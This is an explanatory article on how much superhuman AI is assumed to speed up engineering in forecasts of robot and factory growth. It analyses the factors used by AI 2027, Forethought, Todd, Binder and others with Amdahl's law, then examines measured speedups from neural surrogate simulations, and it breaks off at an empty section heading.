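# How much superhuman AI is assumed to speed up engineering in forecasts of robot and factory growth

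## From design to mass production, and what a speedup multiplies

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast growth in which robots staff factories that make more robots, which then build and staff further factories. Forethought, an institute that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes this loop in its research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Ordinary economies cannot grow this way because nobody can manufacture workers. A country that doubled its stock of machine tools tomorrow would have no one to run the new ones. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) gives this as the reason today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

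Many forecasts of such growth also assume that superhuman AI would do the engineering. Superhuman AI here means AI that does the cognitive work of engineering better and faster than the best human experts. Forecasters express its effect as a speedup factor, which is the old duration divided by the new one. This factor means little unless the reader knows what the forecaster timed, because finishing a stress calculation ten times as fast is very different from finishing a factory ten times as fast.

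Forecasters care how long it takes to get from a design to a working factory because this helps set the doubling time, which is how long the stock of robots (or total output) takes to double. New robots need new factories, and a factory produces nothing until it runs. Forethought points out that a five-month doubling time would require building factories in weeks that now take one to two years.

### How a robot and its factory come into being

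Optimus, the humanoid robot that Tesla put into early production in California in October 2026, is a convenient example because Tesla reports on it every quarter.

Work begins with a specification of what the robot must lift, how long it must run between repairs, and what it may cost. Engineers then choose motors and materials, draw the parts, and simulate loads, heat and motion before building anything. They also have to make sure the design can be built within a budget. *The hardware startup*, an O'Reilly guide for new companies, divides this job into design for manufacture, assembly, test and cost. This stage consists almost entirely of thinking and computing time for simulations. The team spends a little time waiting for physical measurements where it lacks data, for example on how a new gear material wears.

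The next step is prototyping. Each round of designing, building and testing a physical prototype is a build-test cycle, and hardware companies usually group these cycles into three stages with a gate after each. In O'Reilly's account, engineers first assemble units by hand to check that the design functions (engineering verification). They then send tooled parts down a custom assembly line (design verification), and finally study the line more than the product (production verification). According to Embedded Artistry, a website for embedded-systems engineers, up to about 40% of units in early engineering builds can fail, depending on how complex the product is. Engineers can work out why a unit failed by thinking, but they then have to go through the physical steps of waiting for the next set of parts, assembling them and running the test. *Validation Testing in Product Development*, a page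 by the 3D printer maker Formlabs, gives a rule of thumb that changes cost more the further along a product is.

Some faults show only with use. An endurance test runs joints, cables and bearings until they wear, and a certification body may want the results before it approves the machine. Engineers have to think when they plan the test, interpret the damage and write the application. The rest of the time is spent running the machine or waiting for an examiner. Embedded Artistry's *Proto Stage [Proto]* lists finished certifications and acceptable reliability tests among the things a company needs before it raises output. A significant design change during production verification should send the product back to design verification, but companies tend to schedule a second production-verification build instead. Companies also don't always resolve reliability problems before they start production.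 On the day Tesla announced the start of Optimus production, its chief executive, Elon Musk, still listed mechanical reliability and service life among the open problems, as 易 (2026) reported in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* for the Chinese business site Huxiu.

Tooling is the molds, dies and fixtures that shape and hold the parts. Construction covers the building and the machines inside it, and the machines matter more. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organization Epoch AI, stress the work of installing and qualifying precision equipment, developing the process and getting workers able to run it. They estimate that the whole job takes six to nine months at the fastest in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Layout, scheduling and permit applications are thinking work, but concrete needs time to cure, and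 machine tools have a lead time between order and delivery that includes the wait in the supplier's queue as well as fabrication. The construction lag is the whole interval between committing resources to new capital and getting output from it. Tesla avoided a new building in California by clearing out the lines of two discontinued car models. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the Optimus line there under "construction", a heading that includes tool installation; by October, 易 noted, the company had moved it to "early ramp".

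The last stage is production ramp-up, the period between a new line's first unit and its full planned output. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, which models the problem mathematically, attributes the low yields in this period to the firm's poor understanding of the new process. In *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, Terwiesch and Xu trace the difficulty to the many discrepancies between the written recipe for a process and how the process runs at large volume. Finding these discrepancies is intellectual work, as is much of process optimization, the search for machine settings and a work sequence that produce good parts quickly and cheaply. But both require evidence from parts that have gone through the machines, and every deliberate experiment uses capacity that would otherwise go to production in the short run.

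Optimus is near the beginning of this stage. Owens (2026) reported in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that Tesla had installed most of a line capable of making a million robots a year, and that Musk expected to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. The robot has about 10,000 parts, according to 易, and whichever part is supplied most slowly limits output. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (2026), Musk had already predicted that the start would be "quite flat and long". He explained that everything on the robot is new, so Tesla could not go to existing suppliers as it does for wheels and windshields.

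### Which delays count

These stages overlap, so a project takes less time than the sum of its stages. Tesla fitted out its line while its engineers were still struggling with the robot's hands, and any firm in a hurry orders machines with long delivery times before the drawings are final. But some steps can't start until others finish, so the project's duration depends on its critical path, which *Best Practice 6* in the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guidance defines as "the longest continuous sequence of activities" in a schedule. Time saved on other steps doesn't make the project finish sooner. If an AI writes the control software in a day instead of six weeks while everyone is waiting for molds, the robot still ships on the same date.

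### Four kinds of speed

Thinking speed, the rate at which an AI reasons or calculates, is easily confused with the number of copies at work. Developers can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as they have trained it, as Forethought observes, whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach millions of units. More copies can do more work at once, so a thousand of them can compare a thousand gearboxes in an afternoon, but a three-month wear test still takes three months. The copies may help indirectly, by watching twenty test rigs at once or by preparing three designs in case two fail, but then the company is using extra hardware to save time.

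Task time is the time needed to complete one piece of work, such as a gearbox design that is ready to order. It includes thinking, running simulations, waiting for a supplier's reply, and perhaps getting a missing measurement. Project time is the time from specification to full output along the critical path, including all physical waiting. Thinking ten times faster will usually speed up a task by less than ten times, and the whole project by less than that.

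An accurate multiplier can still mislead about a project's progress. A month before Tesla announced the start of production, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Optimus output had recently risen roughly tenfold. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, put the new level at several hundred robots a week and reported that hands were breaking and suppliers could not keep up. The new line's target is about 20,000 a week, so even after the tenfold rise Tesla was at a few percent of its goal, with at least another year to go.

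An economy's growth rate depends on delays too, but also on how much of its output is reinvested in new capacity and how much each machine produces. Growth can be fast even without an engineering speedup. Binder assumes no new technology or superintelligence and uses American production methods from 2017, yet finds that reinvestment would let a fully automated economy double its output about once a year, or in well under two years when the model includes construction lags.

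The effect of a speedup also depends on whether the step happens once or with every new plant. A team can design a robot once and use the drawings in a hundred factories, so faster design brings the first factory forward but has little effect on later doublings. Construction, tooling and ramp-up recur with each plant, so speeding them up shortens every doubling. The distinction is less clear if AI redesigns the robot for each generation of factories. A better design may also raise growth by making robots easier to build. In Forethought's simplified picture, making robots twice as easy to build doubles the growth rate.

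### A project that speeds up only in part

Suppose that thinking takes up a share *f* of the time on a project's critical path, and that AI does this part *s* times as fast while the physical remainder stays as it was. A project that used to last *T* now lasts (1 − *f*)*T* + *fT*/*s*. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speedup of the whole project:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer processors in 1967. If half of the time is thinking, even infinite thinking speed only doubles the pace, because the other half is still there. Other shares give these speedups for the project:

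| Share of critical-path time that is thinking | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 100× faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.08 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

The last column is 1/(1 − *f*). Faster thinking alone can cut a project to a tenth of its time only if thinking makes up at least 90% of the critical path, and to a hundredth only if it makes up at least 99%. In the upper rows, going from tenfold to a hundredfold thinking speed makes little difference.

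The formula can overstate or understate the gain. It overstates the gain when other work done in parallel takes almost as long as the critical path. For example, suppose the design takes twelve months and the factory building, built at the same time, takes ten. Instant design would save only two months, because the building would still take ten.

It understates the gain when better thinking removes physical work. An AI that predicts failures well might need two build-test cycles where a human team needs five. Each cycle it skips takes weeks of machining and testing with it, though no single test runs any faster. If *p* is the factor by which physical time on the critical path shrinks, the speedup becomes

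S = 1 / ((1 − f)/p + f/s)

If half the time goes to thinking and thinking becomes 100 times faster, S is 1.98 as long as the physical work stays the same (*p* = 1), and faster thinking alone could never raise it above 2. Halving the physical work as well raises S to 3.9.

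## The speedups that forecasts assume

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company whose AI systems take over AI research and then much of the economy. The story includes three easily confused speedups. By mid-2028 the company's best system, Agent-5, thinks about 200 times as fast as a person, so its copies experience a century in six months. These copies direct the conversion of existing factories to robot production, which is about 5 times as fast as the 1940s conversion of civilian industry to war production. The economy's growth rate also rises about thirtyfold over a few years.

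In the story, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and officials waive red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers move there for high wages and build factories, following instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Old factories switch to making robots, which help build newer factories that make better robots. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month, twelve times the planned capacity of Tesla's California line.

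In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the factor of 5 "a reasonable guess", after allowing for bottlenecks, for how fast the conversion could go with a million superintelligences in charge, but they say they are very uncertain. The guess covers the whole conversion, and they give no separate figures for design, tooling or ramp-up. If the wartime switch took two to three years, one five times faster would take about five to seven months.

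By the formula in the previous section, thinking 200 times as fast makes the whole conversion five times as fast if thinking used to take up about 80% of the critical path and the physical work goes no faster. That is a high share for a job that consists largely of moving machines, cutting new tooling and waiting for parts. If thinking took up only half of the time, the physical work would also have to go about 2.5 times as fast, and if it took up a quarter, nearly 4 times. Some of this speedup could come from waiving red tape, though wartime governments did that too, and some from robots that are easier to make.

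So the factor of 5 depends mostly on what happens to the physical work, and it hardly matters that the AI is assumed to think 200 times as fast as a person. With the same 80% share, an AI that thought only 20 times as fast would still speed up the conversion by a factor of 4.2.

The thirtyfold rise in growth is not evidence of a large engineering speedup either. Kokotajlo and colleagues start from an economy that doubles every twenty years, so thirtyfold growth means doubling in seven or eight months. Binder's automated economy doubles in about a year without superintelligence. The remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from a combination of better robots, faster engineering, and trade with the human economy, which supplies the zones with things they can't yet make.

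For the longer run, Kokotajlo and colleagues use looser comparisons. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons, so they suggest that a robot economy could perhaps reproduce itself in less than a year. They also note that insect populations often double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. The car comparison is weaker than it looks, because a car plant buys most of its parts and materials. Counting the steel mills, battery plants and hundreds of suppliers, the machinery needed to make those cars weighs far more than the Shanghai factory. A car factory also doesn't make presses or machine tools, which a self-copying industry would need.

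The same group has since published a second scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The 2030 date is itself about two years later than the one in *AI 2027*. Even this slowdown would involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year", according to the summary of *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. This presumably means that the economy doubles every year. Because the figure assumes that governments deliberately hold back progress, it can't serve as a revised estimate of how fast an unrestrained conversion would go.

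### What a gap between two rocket companies can show

Three months before *AI 2027* came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, argued for a much faster expansion in an exchange with the writer Benjamin Todd. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd had estimated that converted car factories could reach about a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, each weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms. A robot weighs about 80 kilograms, and Todd assumed that the factories would be half as efficient after conversion.

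That estimate includes no help from AI. Todd guessed that with superintelligence, the expansion could go 2 to 10 times as fast as anything in history. AI could manage the construction of factories, and the first robots could work on building sites around the clock. The robots' work is extra labor, so only part of Todd's speedup comes from better engineering.

In a January 2025 comment, Kokotajlo proposed a hundredfold rise in output within six months, arguing that SpaceX had moved about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. In reply, Todd accepted a speedup of about five times.

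A fivefold speedup produces a hundredfold rise in six months only if production was already growing extremely fast. Todd mentions that Tesla had many years in which it more than doubled its car production. A hundredfold rise is about 6.6 doublings, which would take 6.6 years at one doubling a year. Growing five times as fast cuts that to 16 months. To finish in six months, a robot maker would have to double production at a rate of 13 times a year. Converting existing factories could give a faster start than Tesla had, but for a fivefold speedup to be enough, their robot output would have to be doubling every four and a half months before any speedup from AI.

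The rocket comparison is partly persuasive. SpaceX reached orbit in 2008, six years after it was founded, while Blue Origin, founded in 2000, took until January 2025. Both had wealthy founders and faced the same physics and American regulators, so the physics does not require a new rocket company to take twenty-four years to reach orbit.

But the gap doesn't show how fast a rocket company could work, because it only measures how much time the slower company wasted. Suppose one firm needs 25 years for a job and another needs 5. The unavoidable part of the job then takes at most 5 years, and it could take 4 years or 4 months. If it takes 4 years, even perfect engineering would make the faster firm only 1.25 times as fast.

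Some of Blue Origin's delay had causes other than worse thinking. It spent years on a small rocket for tourist flights that don't reach orbit, and its first orbital rocket was far larger than SpaceX's first. SpaceX also gained speed by building and testing quickly and being more willing to lose hardware, and its first three launches failed. Any company with enough money can try that approach, but forecasters usually expect superhuman AI to need fewer failed prototypes.

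The possible speedup depends heavily on which firm is the baseline. An average manufacturer might become several times more productive by doing what the best already do. Forethought estimates that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and that the best workers are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average worker in their own firm. In the comments on Forethought's note, a reader passed on an objection from David Manheim, who thinks worker quality has a fat tail, meaning that a few workers are many times better than the rest. In his view, AI that brought everyone up to their level would achieve more than Forethought assumes. If companies differ in the same way, a fivefold gap between two of them would not be surprising, and the average firm's potential gain would be a poor guide to the best firm's.

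Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX. If SpaceX-style management were enough to make production ramp-up five times as fast, Tesla should already have most of that benefit. But its robot line still faces a year or more of ramp-up.

Another objection, from a reader's comment that Todd added to the post, is that factories are very rarely the bottleneck. A car plant depends on a whole region of suppliers, who have their own suppliers. The reader adds that robots are much more complex than cars, with joints that need tight tolerances and individual calibration, and expects the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That estimate is for a robot with 240 independent movements, far more than current humanoids have, so it may be too long for a simpler design. The supplier problem applies to any design, and Tesla ran into it with Optimus.

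### Factors of two to four, and none

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote *The Industrial Explosion* for Forethought, use a smaller factor and apply it to a different quantity, the time factories would need to produce their own value in new capital. In 2022, American factories' annual output was worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, so at that rate this doubling time would be about two years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that superhumanly smart AI in control of the machines might shorten it by a factor of 2 to 4, to between six months and a year.

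This estimate holds physical technology at today's level. The factor therefore covers better use of existing machines, such as fewer stoppages and better planning, but not faster design of new ones. It also divides a doubling time, whereas the factor of 5 in *AI 2027* divides the time a conversion takes. So a forecaster can't average the two numbers or take one as confirmation of the other, even though they look similar.

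Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate is for a humanoid robot that works day and night at twice the pace of an average worker. It would do about $240,000 worth of manual work a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But payback that fast would require building factories in weeks, which they call a 50-fold speedup. They expect this speedup to carry "very large cost penalties" and think it probably isn't possible without significant technological progress.

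Fast growth would also make factories expensive in another way. Firms now spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. Davidson and Hadshar reckon that if robots doubled every year, each year's production would have to cover ten times as much of that cost. They find that both problems more or less disappear at a doubling time of two years. They then shorten the doubling time to about a year, because human thinking might make up half of a robot's production cost and AI would do it almost for free. That last factor of 2 comes from lower costs and doesn't make any step faster.

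A five-month doubling does not strictly require a 50-fold speedup. A factory finished in two months could fit within that time if it were productive enough, and building it would be 6 to 12 times as fast as today's one to two years. Even that speedup is near or above the top of Todd's range.

Binder comes closest to deriving a speedup factor from actual engineering durations. Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?* introduces the series of articles in which he estimates growth from input-output tables. These tables record what each industry buys from every other. In one part, Binder gives each industry its own delays and estimates how far AI could shorten them. He removes all time spent on permits and administration. He cuts physical work to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated, assuming that robot crews work around the clock and assemble large prefabricated pieces.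 Most production cycles, and the work of getting heavy plants running after construction, become about three times as fast. Shipping becomes 1.3 to 3 times as fast, farming and forestry speed up by only 20%, and concrete products cure no faster than today.

The advantage of this method is that real projects have already achieved the record times it uses. Superhuman AI might beat those times, which makes the threefold factor cautious. But the factor is also generous, because record-breaking projects usually get priority for crews, cranes and suppliers, and a hundred factories can't all have priority. Binder also counts only the time to make equipment and leaves out the wait in the supplier's queue, which for some equipment is much longer.

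Denain and Rivière deliberately assume no speedup from AI. They estimate robot production from the growth of comparable products, the time it takes to set up factories, and the supply of components. Other forecasters can apply a speedup factor to this baseline, but they risk counting the same gain twice. Dividing Denain and Rivière's six to nine months for a Chinese factory by Binder's factor of three would give two to three months, but much of Binder's gain comes from bringing ordinary projects up to record speed, and the Chinese figure is already close to a record.

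### Where ten and a hundred come from

The larger speedup estimates in this debate mostly come from writing about research. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, a former biologist and the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that such AI would make major biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent, compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

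He gives several reasons for this guess. A tiny number of researchers make most of the big discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill limits progress more than long experiments do. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could be a general tool for editing genes. And many, perhaps most, of these discoveries don't depend on one another, which lets many groups work on them at once.

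This last reason matters most for the comparison with factories. If ten times as many teams work in parallel, they make ten times as many discoveries each year, even though each discovery takes as long as before. Similarly, starting ten factory projects together produces ten factories, but none is finished sooner. There may well be overlooked ideas in manufacturing, as there were in biology, but better ideas raise the productivity of later plants more than they shorten the construction of the current one.

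Amodei also considers speedups of a hundredfold or more. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical about 100 years of progress in one. The difference is that experiments and hardware design bring a fixed delay, because people need a certain number of rounds to learn what they can't deduce. There is time for those rounds in a decade but not in a single year. In a growing robot industry, some of this delay returns with every new kind of factory, so Amodei's skepticism about the single year is more relevant to factories than his openness about the decade. He lists robotics and manufacturing among the areas that AI could transform, but makes no estimate for them.

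Todd's later article for 80,000 Hours, *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, begins by claiming that feedback loops could speed up societal change "by 10 or even 100 times". For AI research, he reports Davidson's estimate that one year would most likely bring three years of progress, and possibly ten. For science in general, he expects AI to increase the effective number of researchers a hundredfold, and cites Forethought's estimate of a century of technological progress in under ten years. So even in research, a hundredfold increase in researchers goes with progress only ten times as fast, or somewhat more.

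Todd gives quantities for industry but no speedup factor. He suggests converted car factories might make 100 million to a billion robots a year. He also cites Epoch AI's growth models, in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 make total output grow by 30% a year. That is nearly ten times the growth rate of an economy that doubles every twenty years. This growth comes from adding workers and doesn't assume faster engineering.

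Another factor of ten from Forethought does concern factories. Before robots can do physical work well, AI could watch human workers through cameras and microphones and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would produce about twice as much, better organization would add a factor of 3, and office workers moving to manual jobs would add another factor of 2. The product is 12, which they round to 10. This is a one-time rise in the level of output. After that, it speeds up the building of later factories only by providing extra output to invest in them.

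| Forecast | What speeds up | Factor | Stated reason | What the factor leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Rate of major discoveries in biology | At least 10 | Skill limits discovery, and much of the work can run in parallel | Factories |
| Kokotajlo's comment, January 2025 | Robot output | 100 within six months | SpaceX moved about 5 times as fast as Blue Origin | How far anyone could outpace SpaceX |
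| Todd, January 2025 | Growth of robot production | 2 to 10, later about 5 | AI manages construction and robots build around the clock | A separate figure for engineering |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AI thinking | About 200 | An assumption of the story | All physical work |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | Conversion of factories to robots | About 5 | A guess that allows for bottlenecks, with red tape waived | Any breakdown by stage |
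| Forethought, May 2025 | Doubling time | 2 to 4 | AI gets more out of existing machines | New physical technology |
| Denain and Rivière, April 2026 | Nothing | None | A baseline from comparable products, factory timelines and components | Any help from AI |
| Binder, 2026 | Production cycles and the start-up of heavy plants | About 3 | The fastest times that anyone has demonstrated | Supplier queues |
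| 80,000 Hours | Societal change | 10 to 100 | Feedback loops in AI, research and robotics | The duration of any single project |

The forecasts that deal with production mostly assume speedup factors between 2 and 10. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the forecasts are not all independent and only Binder's factor comes from a collection of measured durations. Kokotajlo and Todd discussed the question, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with an earlier Forethought treatment of the industrial explosion.

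### Why skeptics expect a slower expansion

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in *Asterisk* magazine, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves, along with the mines, power plants and chip factories they depend on, without any human labor. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, thinks this will more likely than not happen within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra recalls Lee saying he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within 10 years. They disagree mostly about how quickly the physical side can follow.

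Lee's main evidence is the history of simpler robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus. The robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. Waymo has working self-driving cars but still needs years to get enough of them on the road. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

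Neither company had superhuman AI, so these cases are better evidence about the baseline than about the speedup. Lee isn't sure what held Starship back, but suggests a mixture of engineering for reliability, human maintenance work and thin profits. Superhuman AI could help a great deal with the reliability engineering. Thin profits are a question of demand, which faster engineering would change only by making the robots cheaper. If a factor of 5 applied to Lee's whole 10 to 20 years, the expansion would take 2 to 4 years, so someone could accept his reading of history and still expect fast growth. The main disagreement is over whether the factor applies to the whole period.

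Lee is most convincing on repair. When Cotra asks whether one could extrapolate once the number of capable robots was doubling every year, Lee agrees that production growth and falling costs are predictable once they have started. But he worries about robots breaking down. If an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy a million of them, and a better motor would need its own endurance test. Lee also thinks companies will often prefer a cheap, specialized machine and a person to do the last 1% of the job, which would limit demand for humanoids even if they worked.

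The two also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on such work well in advance, because it would be profitable. She also expects later systems to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly from textbooks and trial and error. Training in advance would get around Lee's problem for existing processes. But a new robot factory would use a process that nobody has run yet, so the AI would depend more on trial and error, which takes machine time.

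Lee and Cotra both name observations that would change their minds. Lee would expect a faster expansion if humanoids became cheaper, easier to repair and more numerous sooner than he expects. Robots with poor hands would count too if companies bought many of them. Cotra would move her dates later if general-purpose robot control stopped improving, or if machines weren't taking over more of the work in chip and power production. She also wants to see whether robot hands improve steadily, and whether a good hand is beyond current knowledge or just too expensive.

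Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues more broadly that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become and much less about how hard particular technologies are to build. It treats comparisons with fast-breeding organisms as weak evidence. Fruit flies prove that physical things can double in days, but nobody knows whether the analogy holds for machines that AI builds. This criticism applies to the longer-run speeds in *AI 2027* and *The Industrial Explosion*, which both use such comparisons. The factors of 5 and 2 to 4 don't depend on these comparisons, but they are still guesses about a whole process with few of its parts worked out.

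Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state how many AI workers there are and how fast they run, and then estimate how long development would take. The only public example it could think of was Binder's study of a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labor could double in weeks. Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model a mind much smarter than ours by suggesting that researchers assume a billion AIs that only match top human experts. If those AIs could build the technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, researchers can debate which further ability would make the difference.

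## Faster design iterations

Most of the speedup factors in these forecasts are guesses about whole projects, but engineers have measured speedups of more than a hundredfold for single design calculations. Before building anything, engineers repeat a loop that includes these calculations until the design looks good enough.

Each round of the loop begins with an engineer drawing the part in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores it as an editable model, so changing one dimension also updates the features that depend on it. Simulation software then divides the shape into a mesh of small elements and solves the equations of physics on them. This is called computational fluid dynamics for flowing air or water and finite element analysis for solid parts, where it predicts stresses, displacements, natural frequencies and buckling loads. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite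 Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) points out that engineering audits require these quantities, so a CAD model can't pass one just by having the right shape. The engineer compares the results with the requirements, decides what to change, and starts the next round.

Simulation is often the longest wait in a design round. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) write in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* that simulating a three-dimensional part that bends permanently or touches other parts takes hours, so a design study is usually limited to a few dozen runs. AI can shorten the design process by making each simulation faster or by reaching a good design in fewer rounds.

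### Replacing the simulation

A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. Engineers run the simulation on a sample of designs, train a neural network on the results, and use the network to predict the simulation's results for other designs.

In *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention*, Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network at the carmaker SEAT to predict how a car deforms when it hits a pole sideways at 33 km/h. They ran 200 simulations spread across the possible combinations of eight quantities, including the point of impact and the thickness of the sheet metal in the sill. They used 150 simulations for training, 25 for validation and 25 for the final test. The network predicts how about 280,000 points on the car's structure move over 70 milliseconds. Each prediction is the starting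 point for the next time step, so early errors can grow.

The trained network simulates a crash in 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor, about 350 times faster than the ordinary solver, which takes about 15 minutes on a computing cluster. By the end of the crash, the best network's displacements were off by 1.4% on average. Its errors matter more for the space left for the occupant, which Curtosi and colleagues measure between the pillar behind the front door and the tunnel in the middle of the floor. The error in that measurement had a standard deviation of 10 millimeters across designs. An engineer could use such a network to discard bad designs, but not to approve a car that is a few millimeters from the limit.

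Curtosi and colleagues also mention speedups of up to 20,000 times. That figure is an extrapolation, because it comes from dividing the 10 to 15 hours that a full-scale crash model takes by the 2.6 seconds that the network needs for a reduced model.

Aerodynamic surrogates can be more accurate. Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Faster by Design*, trained one on 625 simulations of a simplified Le Mans race car from the Italian manufacturer Dallara. Its average error was 0.6% for drag and 0.7% for downforce. It could test a range of angles for the rear diffuser, the rising part of the underbody, in seconds on one graphics processor. Ordinary simulations of the same angles would take tens of thousands of core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). The speedup therefore depends on how many cores run the simulations. With a thousand cores, for example, 20,000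 core-hours take 20 hours.

Dallara had set two error limits in advance, one for exploring concepts and one for replacing the simulation. For drag, the network met the first on all 20 parts of the car and the second on 18. It tended to smooth out the steepest pressure changes, for example at the tips of the wings. Thumiger and colleagues want to speed up the early rounds and keep the solver. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) describes the same approach for the front of a car. Stylists use the surrogate to see which of two shapes would injure a pedestrian's leg less, and engineers then check the chosen shape with a detailed simulation.

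### What the training data cost

The factor of 350 leaves out the simulations that SEAT had to run first, which took 50 hours of solver time (200 runs of 15 minutes each). The speedup for a whole study therefore depends on how many designs the engineers evaluate. The table leaves out the time needed to train the network on eight graphics processors, so the true speedups are somewhat lower.

| Designs evaluated | Solver alone | Training simulations plus surrogate | Speedup |
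|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 hours | 50.1 hours | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 250 hours | 50.7 hours | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 hours | 57 hours | 44 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 hours | 122 hours | 205 |

The whole study becomes a hundred times faster only at about 28,000 designs. Without the surrogate, nobody would run that many crash simulations, so in practice engineers search more designs and probably get a better car, and only part of the benefit is finishing earlier. A company with many computers can also run the 200 training simulations in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation, which can be very large. The roughly 8,000 car simulations behind one public aerodynamics dataset took more than three million processor hours, according to *CarBench* (2025).

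Engineers can spread this cost over many projects only if the surrogate also works for the next product, and so far it mostly doesn't. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested five surrogates trained on one family of sedans. Their pressure errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.28 on that family, and from 0.58 to 1.27 on two other datasets of road cars. The surrogate with the smallest error on the original sedans had the largest error of the five on one of the other datasets. Some of the increase in error comes from differences in how the datasets' makers simulated the airflow, not from the cars' shapes.

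Nerrise and colleagues then retrained the surrogates on ten simulations from each new dataset. The errors fell sharply, but networks trained from scratch on the same ten simulations did about as well. In more than half of the comparisons, the earlier training brought no advantage. SEAT's network may have the same weakness, since Curtosi and colleagues tested it only within the range of designs it was trained on. Crashes are also hard for networks to learn. In *CarCrashNet*, Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) list contact, large deformation, permanent bending and material failure among the reasons. They ran 14,742 simulations of a bumper beam and 825 of whole cars to give researchers more data.

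This limits how much surrogates help with a new kind of robot. A company that changes the thickness of an arm can reuse its surrogate, but one that invents a new joint has to run a new set of slow simulations first.

### Faster than what?

A speedup also depends on how good the old method was. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, rechecked published speed claims for software that computes where a structure should have material and where it should have holes. Published timings implied that one neural network was 134 times as fast as the ordinary method. When Yang and Wang ran both programs on the same computer, the factor was 79. It fell to 19 when they replaced the ordinary program with an efficient version of the same algorithm, and to 3.5 when they also stopped that program as soon as its design was as stiff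 as the network's.

They chose that stopping point after seeing the results, which favors the ordinary method. But a second network was slower than the ordinary method on all six two-dimensional problems once the designs had to be equally stiff. Of six further methods, two kept their advantage, one lost part of it, one was slower, and two could not be compared fairly. Fluid simulation has the same problem. Yang and Wang cite an earlier audit by McGreivy and Hakim, who found weak baselines in 60 of 76 articles.

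This criticism applies less to SEAT's factor of 350, because Curtosi and colleagues compared their network with a commercial solver that carmakers use. Yang and Wang's result also gives some support to the case for faster design, because better programming alone made the ordinary method about four times as fast, with no training data and no loss of accuracy. Superhuman AI could look for similar gains in other simulation software, and these would also apply to new kinds of machine.

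### AI agents as designers

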